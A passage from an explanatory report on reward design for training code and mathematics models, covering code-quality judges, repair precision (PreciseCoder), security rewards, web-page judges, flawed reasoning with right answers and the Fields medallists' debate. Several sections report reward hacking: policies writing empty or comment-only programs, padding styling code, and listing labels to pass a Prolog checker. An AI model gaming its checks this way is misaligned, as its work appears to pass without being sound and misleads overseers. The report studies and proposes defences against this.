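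Model judges have a mixed record. On one benchmark, their readability scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Kadam got much better agreement by giving Claude Opus 5.5 a written marking guide and correcting for length. On a sample of 440 outputs, the judge agreed with Kadam's own ratings at a weighted kappa of 0.74. A second engineer, who rated 383 of the outputs, agreed with Kadam at 0.63. That engineer is a colleague of Kadam's, so other programmers might agree less.

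*SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests more directly whether code is easy to change by having agents extend their own programs through 196 checkpoints across 36 problems. Besides running tests, it measures verbosity (the share of redundant code) and structural erosion (the build-up of complexity in a few parts of the program). No agent completed a whole problem, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion grew in 77% of the runs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source Python projects. Instructions to write clean code improved the first version but did not slow the later decline in quality.

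A developer could base a reward on whether later changes to the code succeed, but every attempt would then need several more rounds of work before it got a score. The score would also depend on the agent that made the later changes.

Some evidence suggests that code quality improves as models become more capable. Across 13 current models, Kadam found that models that solved more contest problems also produced fewer maintainability and security warnings per thousand lines, with correlations of −0.96 and −0.97. Speed was almost unrelated to problem-solving, with a correlation of 0.22. These correlations do not show that training on tests improves quality, because developers may also have trained their strongest models on cleaner code.

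### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers, the programmers who decide what enters a project, judge all these qualities together. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They would have refused to merge about half of the patches that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the refused share at between half and two thirds, depending on the model. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had already accepted, which gave METR a baseline for the reviewers' strictness.

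According to The Decoder, many of the rejected patches had not fixed the underlying problem, a failure that better tests could have caught, so poor style alone does not explain most of the rejections. The study covers agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and gave them no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor normally would.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, is meant to make a maintainer's decision about whether to merge a patch repeatable. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The grading combines hidden tests with a rubric, a list of written criteria for a model judge. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) explains that failing certain criteria, called blockers, would stop a merge. Blockers include correctness, performance and limits on what the patch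 may touch. Failing other criteria, such as style and readability, only lowers the score. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the rubric also covers whether a patch breaks existing behaviour and follows the project's conventions.

In Kadam's tests of current models, the quality criteria lowered scores on FrontierCode by only 1.25 to 7.59 points, far less than the gap of about 40 points on SusVibes. Strict functional tests may therefore catch much of what maintainers would reject, at least for recent models, but they do not catch most of the security problems.

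### Gains that appear only on the rewarded measure

A policy trained on a quality score can raise the score without improving the code. Kadam describes a policy that was trained only on such a score and wrote empty programs or nothing but comments. In another study, a model revised code until CodeQL reported no more issues, but human reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions.

Requiring the tests to pass rules out empty programs, but it does not ensure that every measured gain in quality is real. Kadam trained Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, using GRPO with a reward that combined passing tests with having no warnings from Pylint or the security scanners. The trained model was compared with the untrained one, both using best-of-4, which discards attempts that fail the public tests and keeps the one with the fewest weighted warnings.

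| Measure | One attempt, untrained | Best-of-4, untrained | Best-of-4, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines | 26.5 | 19.2 | 12.9 |
| Programs with a security warning (%) | 44.8 | 35.6 | 27.7 |
| Cognitive complexity | 9.8 | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Judge's score for maintainability (1–5) | 3.74 | 4.48 | 4.51 |
| Working and secure, CWEval (%) | 49.5 | 55.4 | 56.2 |
| Working and secure, BaxBench (%) | 33.0 | 40.1 | 38.2 |

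Training clearly reduced the warnings, which the reward had counted. On the other four measures, the differences between the last two columns are within the 95% margin of error. The drop in security warnings did not lead to a measurable rise in secure code on CWEval and BaxBench, which test security by running the programs.

A broader comparison shows the same pattern. Kadam used Gemma 4 31B to test 66 published techniques for improving code, including prompts, feedback loops, teams of agents and further training. Only one technique beat best-of-*n* by more than the margin of error on the main measure of the quality it targets, and 22 did worse. If all 66 were exactly as good as best-of-*n*, about two would beat it by that margin by chance.

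Most of the techniques improved on a single attempt, but a developer could usually get as much improvement by sampling about four programs and picking the highest-ranked one (best-of-*n*). The comparison favors best-of-*n* over the 15 maintainability techniques, because the ranking uses Pylint and their main measure is the Pylint score. This overlap doesn't explain the results for the 29 security techniques. Of these, 23 triggered fewer alarms than best-of-*n* on a rule-based detector, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that were both working and secure. The techniques were tested on a single mid-sized model, so the results may not hold for others.

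### Repairs that change too much

A repair can pass every test while rewriting lines that were fine. Each unnecessary change takes a reviewer's time and may break something that the tests don't cover. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) investigated whether using tests as the training reward encourages such changes. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO to repair buggy programs and rewarded it only for passing the tests.

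Once the pass rate levelled off, the average repair in training grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. The policy also became more likely to change correct code. It left 30.8% of 200 bug-free programs unchanged at the start of training, but only 20.5% by the end. It never saw a correct program in training, so it was never rewarded for leaving one unchanged.

The obvious remedy is to penalise long edits, but a short edit is not necessarily a good one. Among the untrained model's attempts, brevity had a correlation of only 0.13 with passing the tests. Zhan and colleagues instead check which edited lines the repair needs. Each training program is a correct one with a planted bug, so the correct repair is known. The procedure has four steps:

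1. Compare the policy's version with the buggy program and match each block of edits to a planted bug.
2. Take the known repair, replace its fix for that bug with the policy's block, and run the tests. If they pass, the policy has fixed the bug.
3. Find the smallest part of the block that still fixes it.
4. Calculate recall, the share of bugs fixed, and precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needed.

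With ℓ edited lines in total, precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_i f_i \,\min\big(e_i,\; d_i + \epsilon\big)$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the policy fixed bug *i* and 0 otherwise, $e_i$ is the number of lines in the smallest sufficient part, $d_i$ is the length of the known fix and ε allows a few extra lines. The reward gives a weight of two thirds to the test result and one third to the $F_1$ score that combines precision and recall.

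The function `largest` from the beginning, whose loop stops one element early, is a simple example. A policy that corrects only the loop line makes one edit, which is necessary, so its precision is 1. Another policy corrects the loop and also renames the variable `best`, which changes five lines in total. Its precision is 1/5 and its $F_1$ is 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.33. Both repairs pass every test, but they receive rewards of 1 and 0.78 before normalisation.

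Zhan and colleagues normalise the two parts of the reward separately within each group. With groups of six attempts, a passing repair always gets a larger advantage than a failing one if the weight on $F_1$ is below 0.37. If every attempt in a group passes, only $F_1$ distinguishes them, so training favours the more precise repairs.

The table gives results on held-out bugs and, in the last two columns, on 1,512 correct programs that the model was asked to fix.

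| Model | Training | Passed (%) | Precision (%) | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone (%) | Correct programs broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | none | 36.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 | 30.6 | 19.3 |
| | tests only | 55.1 | 30.0 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| | PreciseCoder | 55.3 | 64.9 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | none | 41.2 | 43.9 | 13.7 | 36.6 | 18.7 |
| | tests only | 63.9 | 41.7 | 11.9 | 30.7 | 11.4 |
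| | PreciseCoder | 62.5 | 67.7 | 3.0 | 51.6 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | none | 72.9 | 49.8 | 7.4 | 31.1 | 15.5 |
| | tests only | 76.3 | 43.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 |
| | PreciseCoder | 79.3 | 79.2 | 2.6 | 45.8 | 11.1 |

PreciseCoder cuts edits to about three lines without clearly lowering the pass rate. A method that penalises edit length comes fairly close on the smallest model, with edits of 3.7 lines and a pass rate of 53.3%, but its pass rate falls more on the 9B model, to 59.3%.

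The case against training on tests alone is weaker than the growth in edits suggests. On held-out bugs, the two smaller models edited slightly fewer lines after this training than before, although a smaller share of those lines was necessary. All three models altered more correct programs but broke fewer of them, so many of the extra edits were harmless. The models already over-edited before training on tests, which did not fix the problem and made some forms of it worse.

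The training bugs were all single-line errors, but precision also rose by 17 to 20 points on multi-line and repository-level bugs. PreciseCoder's reward requires a known repair and additional test runs for each block. This is practical for planted bugs, but a request for a new feature has no single minimal solution to compare with. For repairs, the reward lets a program check the precision of a repair, which reviewers normally judge by eye.

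### Reward models for speed, style and security

Where no such check exists, a learned judge can score the code instead. In the benchmark by Paul and colleagues, most reward models without special training do poorly on the four criteria other than correctness. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Speed | Memory use | Maintainability | Security |
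|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 61.3 | 66.4 | 65.8 | 73.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B, trained on correctness only | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Themis-RM-32B | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |

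Most existing models score between 50% and 75% on these criteria. AceCodeRM, which was trained on test results, is at or below chance on three of the four. Adding training pairs for the other criteria raised accuracy by 18 to 25 points between the two versions of Themis-RM-8B.

The Themis models' high scores measure how often they agree with the labels on the test pairs. Most of the maintainability and security pairs are GitHub files before and after a change that several language models had classified as an improvement. These labels don't show whether the new version was easier to work with or withstood an attack. The training and test pairs were also selected by the same procedure, as they were for correctness. The memory results come from only 289 pairs.

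Even Themis-RM-32B does worst on speed, the criterion easiest for a developer to check by running the program. Paul and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these scores, so nobody knows how accurate the scores would remain if a policy were trained to maximise them.

In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026), Quan, Li and colleagues trained a policy with a learned judge for security. A teacher model marks the tokens in each program that implement a protection, such as an input check, and each marked token receives a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it sets a penalty based on severity, and all the program's tokens share the penalty equally. The policy can therefore learn which part of a program made it safe, which a single score for the whole program would not show.

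On CWEval, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's Python programs that both worked and were secure rose from 45.0% to 54.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same security data had already raised it to 47.8%. For C and C++, the share rose from 28.9% to 38.5%. CWEval runs the programs, so these results are better evidence than a drop in scanner warnings, but it has only 119 tasks across all its languages.

A longer run might expose a loophole in the reward formula. Each marked token adds to the bonus, while the total penalty for a given vulnerability stays the same regardless of the program's length. A policy could therefore earn more by adding needless checks than by removing the vulnerability. Summing step scores in mathematics led to the same kind of padding.

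### Judging a finished web page

Web pages are hard to test because their code may run without errors and still produce an ugly layout or a menu that doesn't open. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a model judge that reads the source code, looks at screenshots and works through a checklist. The checklists average 25.9 items per task. About 38% of the items cover functionality, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

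The judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.91 for two versions of the judge. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of 15,698 individual pairs of pages, though some of these disagreements may come from ties. Averaging over hundreds of tasks hides mistakes that matter in training, where the reward depends on comparing a few attempts at one task.

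When the Qwen Team used judges of this kind as a reward, the policy learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer styling code and scripts. This weakness had originally made developers distrust learned rewards.

The team's second judge interacts with the page. A model reads a description of the page and plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the result. A judge model then checks the source code and frames from the recording against the checklist. Planning all the actions at once takes less computation than letting an agent react to each result, but the plan cannot adapt if the page behaves unexpectedly.

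Training with this judge gave better results on test tasks than training with either static judge, and code length stayed stable. The team also used the judge to pick the best of four attempts for ordinary fine-tuning, which raised an intermediate model's score from 78 to 84 on an internal benchmark with human graders. The paper does not report the same experiment with a static judge, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from having the judge operate the page.

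The Qwen Team attributes the stable length to a reward based on what the page does. This is plausible because code with no visible effect does not change the recording. But the judge model still sees the source code, and a policy could learn to make pages that look impressive only during a short, predictable series of clicks.

### Limiting what a judge can reward

*The Verification Horizon* describes the choice as a trade-off between scalability, coverage and resistance to exploitation. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what a user wants. Model judges also scale easily and cover more, but a policy can learn to exploit them. Expert reviewers cover the most and are hard to fool, but there are far too few of them to score every attempt.

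Adding a judge to a test suite therefore makes the reward partly exploitable again, though less so if the tests come first. If the judge can only rank programs that have passed, as in the combined reward HERO, the policy can't gain reward from well-presented code that fails the tests. It can still learn to write passing programs with long comments, superfluous checks or other features that the judge scores highly.

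The judge's influence also grows as the policy improves. If each attempt has a 50% chance of passing, all eight programs in a group pass 0.4% of the time. At a 95% pass rate, all eight pass 66% of the time, and in those groups only the judge's scores determine which programs training reinforces. Not dividing the judge's part of the reward by the standard deviation would keep small differences in its scores from producing large updates.

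A developer should leave as little as possible to a learned judge. Time limits on large inputs can replace its opinion on speed, and attacks on the running program can replace its opinion on security. For repairs with a known solution, precision can replace the judge's opinion. Scanners work better as a filter for serious warnings than as a score to maximise. A learned judge is probably worth the risk for naming, structure and fit with the rest of the project, if the developer checks its effect by a different method. The best check for maintainability is to have experienced programmers review a sample of passing programs without knowing the judge's scores. This review should be repeated during training because the policy's coding patterns will change.

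## Judging the reasoning behind a correct answer or checked proof

In mathematics, as in code, a response can pass its check and still lack something the developer wanted. An answer checker doesn't check the reasoning, so a policy can receive the full reward for a solution that makes no sense. A proof checker checks every step, but not whether the proof explains anything or whether the theorem was worth proving.

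### Two errors that cancel

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, print a flawed solution to a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) of 2024. The corners of a rhombus *ABCD* lie on the hyperbola

$$\frac{x^2}{20} - \frac{y^2}{24} = 1$$

and its diagonals cross at the origin *O*. The task is to find the largest number that is less than *BD*² for every such rhombus.

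The diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular. If *OB* makes an angle θ with the *x*-axis, putting the coordinates of *B* and *A* into the equation gives

$$\frac{1}{OB^2} = \frac{\cos^2\theta}{20} - \frac{\sin^2\theta}{24}, \qquad \frac{1}{OA^2} = \frac{\sin^2\theta}{20} - \frac{\cos^2\theta}{24}$$

The two right-hand sides add up to 1/20 − 1/24 = 1/120. Since 1/*OA*² is positive, *OB*² is more than 120, and *BD*², which is four times as large, is more than 480. Moving *A* far out along the hyperbola brings *BD*² as close to 480 as one likes, so the answer is 480.

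Qwen2.5-32B also answered 480, but it made two errors that cancelled out. First, it assumed that the rhombus is a square. In a square, *OA* equals *OB*, so 2/*OB*² = 1/120 and *BD*² is 960, twice the correct value. Second, it called the diagonal *a* and gave a point on the hyperbola the coordinates (*a*/2, *a*/2). That point should be *a*/2 from the origin, but it is *a*/√2 away. The equation then becomes *a*²/80 − *a*²/96 = 1, which gives *a*² = 480, half the value for a square.

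An answer checker gives this solution the same reward as the correct one. Changing the numbers in the problem would not expose the mistake either, because both methods give 4*pq*/(*q* − *p*) for any denominators *p* < *q* in place of 20 and 24. A policy that learned the flawed method would earn the reward on every problem of this form, but would lose it when asked about an actual square.

### How often right answers have unsound steps

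IneqMath, the set of olympiad inequalities described earlier, measures both right answers and fully sound solutions. Sheng and colleagues ran models on its 200 test problems and counted a solution as sound only if it passed the final-answer judge and all four step judges. The last column shows the share of right answers that had sound solutions.

| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer and sound steps (%) | Right answers with sound steps (%) |
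|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5 | 6.0 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 65.0 | 15.5 | 24 |
| o1 | 62.5 | 8.0 | 13 |
| o3 | 37.0 | 21.0 | 57 |

A limit of 10,000 tokens probably cut off many of o3's attempts. With more tokens, its share of fully sound solutions rose to about 31%, while o1's stayed at 8%.

Across all the models, 85.0% of solutions had a step without proper justification and 59.7% generalised from a few examples. Inequalities invite the second fault. With *f*(*x*, *y*) as shorthand for the square root of *x*² + (1 − *y*)², one training problem asks for the largest *C* such that

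$$f(a,b) + f(b,c) + f(c,a) \ge C$$

for all real *a*, *b* and *c*. A solver who tries only *a* = *b* = *c* finds that the smallest value occurs at 1/2 and answers 3√2/2. That is correct, but the solver has no argument for unequal values.

These figures probably overstate how often the reasoning is wrong, because they count missing justifications as well as false steps, and the step judges sometimes flag correct steps. In addition, about half the problems are multiple choice, and always giving the most common answer would get 26% of those right. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and o3's much better ratio suggests that newer models may do better still.

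### The argument that answers are enough

Wen and colleagues argue that a reward for right answers also favours correct reasoning, even if the policy sometimes reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. Let *p* be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the probability that such an attempt ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for an attempt with flawed reasoning. They assume that α is larger than β.

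The rest of the argument follows the theory of random checker errors, with reasoning in place of answers and α − β as Youden's index. Correct reasoning gets a positive average advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one, so training should make correct reasoning more common. The argument shares that theory's weakness of treating all flawed attempts alike.

Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning (*p* = 0.2), which reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9), while flawed reasoning reaches it 30% of the time (β = 0.3). Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of +0.97 and flawed reasoning −0.24, although 57% of the rewarded attempts are flawed. But a flawed method that always reached the right answer would get +1.18, more than correct reasoning gets on average. The method in the hyperbola problem would reach the right answer on every problem of that form. Wen and colleagues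 acknowledge that training can reinforce bad reasoning when their assumption fails.

To test the argument, they needed a measure that includes the reasoning. Pass@*K* is the probability that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. Their version, CoT-Pass@*K* (for "chain of thought", the written reasoning), also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. If *D* of *G* sampled attempts meet both conditions, the estimate is

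$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

If two of four attempts have the right answer and one of those two has sound reasoning, Pass@2 is 0.83 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.5.

The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model that read each solution three times. Wen and colleagues report separate results for solutions it approved at least once, at least twice, and all three times. They also inspected by hand some cases where the answers were occasionally right but the judge approved none of the solutions.

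The measure matters for a dispute about what this kind of training does. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that a model without this training catches up with its trained version if both get enough attempts, which suggested that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern on AIME problems when they counted correct answers. When they counted only solutions with approved reasoning, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed clearly ahead, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a third benchmark, which had many physics problems. Training also produced no clear gap in mathematics with many attempts for a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from another model's reasoning.

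The judge may have approved some bad reasoning, since the hand checks focused on solutions it had rejected. But the policy was never trained against this judge, so training did not reward outputs that fooled it.

In a second test, which did not use the judge's scores, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on solutions from different stages of the training run. Solutions from later stages led to more correct answers, even when the judge had found errors in those solutions. This suggests that the reasoning became more useful, at least for reaching correct answers.

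After 400 steps of their own repeat of the training run, the policy gave the right answer nearly every time on most of the training questions it had fully learned. For the median question among these, the judge approved the reasoning in only about 70% of the right answers. The reward can't correct the remaining 30%, because a group in which every answer is right produces no update.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

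Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a shortcut of the kind that Wen and colleagues' assumption rules out. Their tasks describe some trains and ask for a rule that explains which ones go east. In a tiny version, the first train goes east and the second goes west:

```prolog
has_car(train1, car1).   color(car1, red).
has_car(train2, car2).   color(car2, blue).
```

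A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car":

```prolog
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), color(C, red).
```

The checker tests only whether the submitted rule gives every train the right label. The single line `eastbound(train1).` also passes, although it only repeats the label from the task. Some models made such an answer look like a rule by naming individual cars in its conditions.

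Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and cars while leaving their colours and other properties unchanged. If `train1` becomes `x7`, the rule about red cars still works, but the list refers to a train that no longer exists. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the check with the new names. The table covers the 250 hardest tasks.

| Model | Solved with a rule that survives renaming (%) | Shortcuts (of 250) |
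|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 184 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 7 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that RLVR causes the shortcuts, since they found none in models trained without it. The comparison alone is weak evidence, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models and because OLMo-3 took no shortcuts even though it was trained with RLVR. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took a few.

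Helff and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renamed check. With the original checker as the reward, the two scores diverged at about step 250, and by the end the original checker's score was about 3.5 points higher on a 10-point scale. The scores did not diverge when the renamed check was the reward. The experiment covered one kind of puzzle, apparently with one run per checker, but it shows that a small change to the check can remove the incentive.

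The two papers are compatible. A list of labels always passes the original checker, so β is 1 for this shortcut and correct reasoning cannot be more reliable. Most mathematics problems have no shortcut that always works, so rewarding correct answers will usually favour sound methods. Trying only *a* = *b* = *c* may come close to always working for symmetric inequalities, which makes them riskier to train on than their easily checked answers make them seem.

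### What a checked proof leaves out

Lean rejects unjustified steps, so a formal proof cannot rely on errors that cancel each other out. If the formal statement matches the problem, the remaining questions are whether the proof explains the result, whether a person can follow it, and whether the result matters.

The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is *n*². In one proof, adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². This confirms the formula but does not show how anyone would have thought of it. In another proof, adding an L-shaped border of 2*n* + 1 dots to an *n*-by-*n* square of dots produces the next square, which shows where the squares come from. A proof checker would accept formal versions of both, and each would earn a reward of 1.

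A proof can be too long to follow even if every step is simple. Reading the 13 million lines of the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at one line per second would take 150 days without a break. Lean also accepts any valid proof, even if the theorem is as trivial as 2 + 2 = 4. This matters little while the developer chooses the problems, but a policy that proposes its own theorems could earn unlimited rewards for trivial ones.

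### The Fields medallists' declaration

These qualities are central to a public dispute among mathematicians. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration on 11 September by himself and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems, but object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

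A Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), covers a joint warning by 25 Fields medallists about AI solutions to mathematical problems. In its account, a solution to a famous problem has usually brought a new method or concept, which other mathematicians then discuss and simplify until students can learn it. The signatories say that companies have announced some AI solutions too hastily for anyone to write them up properly, identify the new ideas and credit earlier work. They also worry that the training of mathematicians will suffer, because mathematicians develop their abilities by working on problems.

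Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding cannot work out which questions they need answered. Correct answers alone would therefore be less useful than they sound, even to someone who cares only about applications.

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. But he rejects ranking understanding above problem-solving. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while for others it is the reverse. Gowers places himself on a spectrum between the two and does not want to call either attitude wrong.

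In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the standards for understanding and proof have changed before, for instance with computer-assisted proofs. Groups of mathematicians may have to interpret what an AI system produces, as they already do with very long human proofs.

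The two sides are closer on reward design than they appear, since neither treats a correct proof as the whole of mathematics. If Gowers is right, a proof checker measures much of what some mathematicians want and less of what others want. The declaration's warning still applies to training, because rewarding a policy only for solved problems does not encourage instructive proofs.

*If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that universities give academic credit for "motivated explanations", as they have for proofs of open problems. A developer who wanted to reward such explanations would first need a way to recognise them.

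### Which of these qualities a program could check

Programs could test more of these qualities than current rewards do. The table lists some possible checks and what a person would still have to judge with each.

| Quality | Possible check | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is general | Rename the objects, then apply the rule to new cases | Whether the rule is a natural one |
| The method behind an answer is valid | Ask related questions on which likely wrong methods fail | Whether the written steps are sound |
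| The proof has no useless parts | Delete lemmas or hypotheses and run Lean again | Whether the remaining steps are easy to follow |
| The proof teaches something | Give it to another solver and test that solver on related problems | Whether it explains the result to a person |
| The theorem is worth proving | Search for known versions and for later proofs that use it | Whether anyone should care about it |

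Only renaming is supported by evidence from a training run, and it needs the second half of that check. A policy could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars, without using any names, and that list would still pass after renaming but fail on new trains.

The checks lower in the table are weaker substitutes for what the developer wants. A proof that helps another model may not help a person, and a policy could make its theorems look useful by citing them in its own later proofs.

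Using a learned judge to score the written steps would cover more of the reasoning, but policies have quickly exploited such judges. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 43% of the gain in reward from such a judge disappeared when the researchers rephrased the policy's responses. Rephrasing is therefore a useful test of the judge. If the score falls while the mathematics stays the same, the policy has been earning part of its reward for wording.
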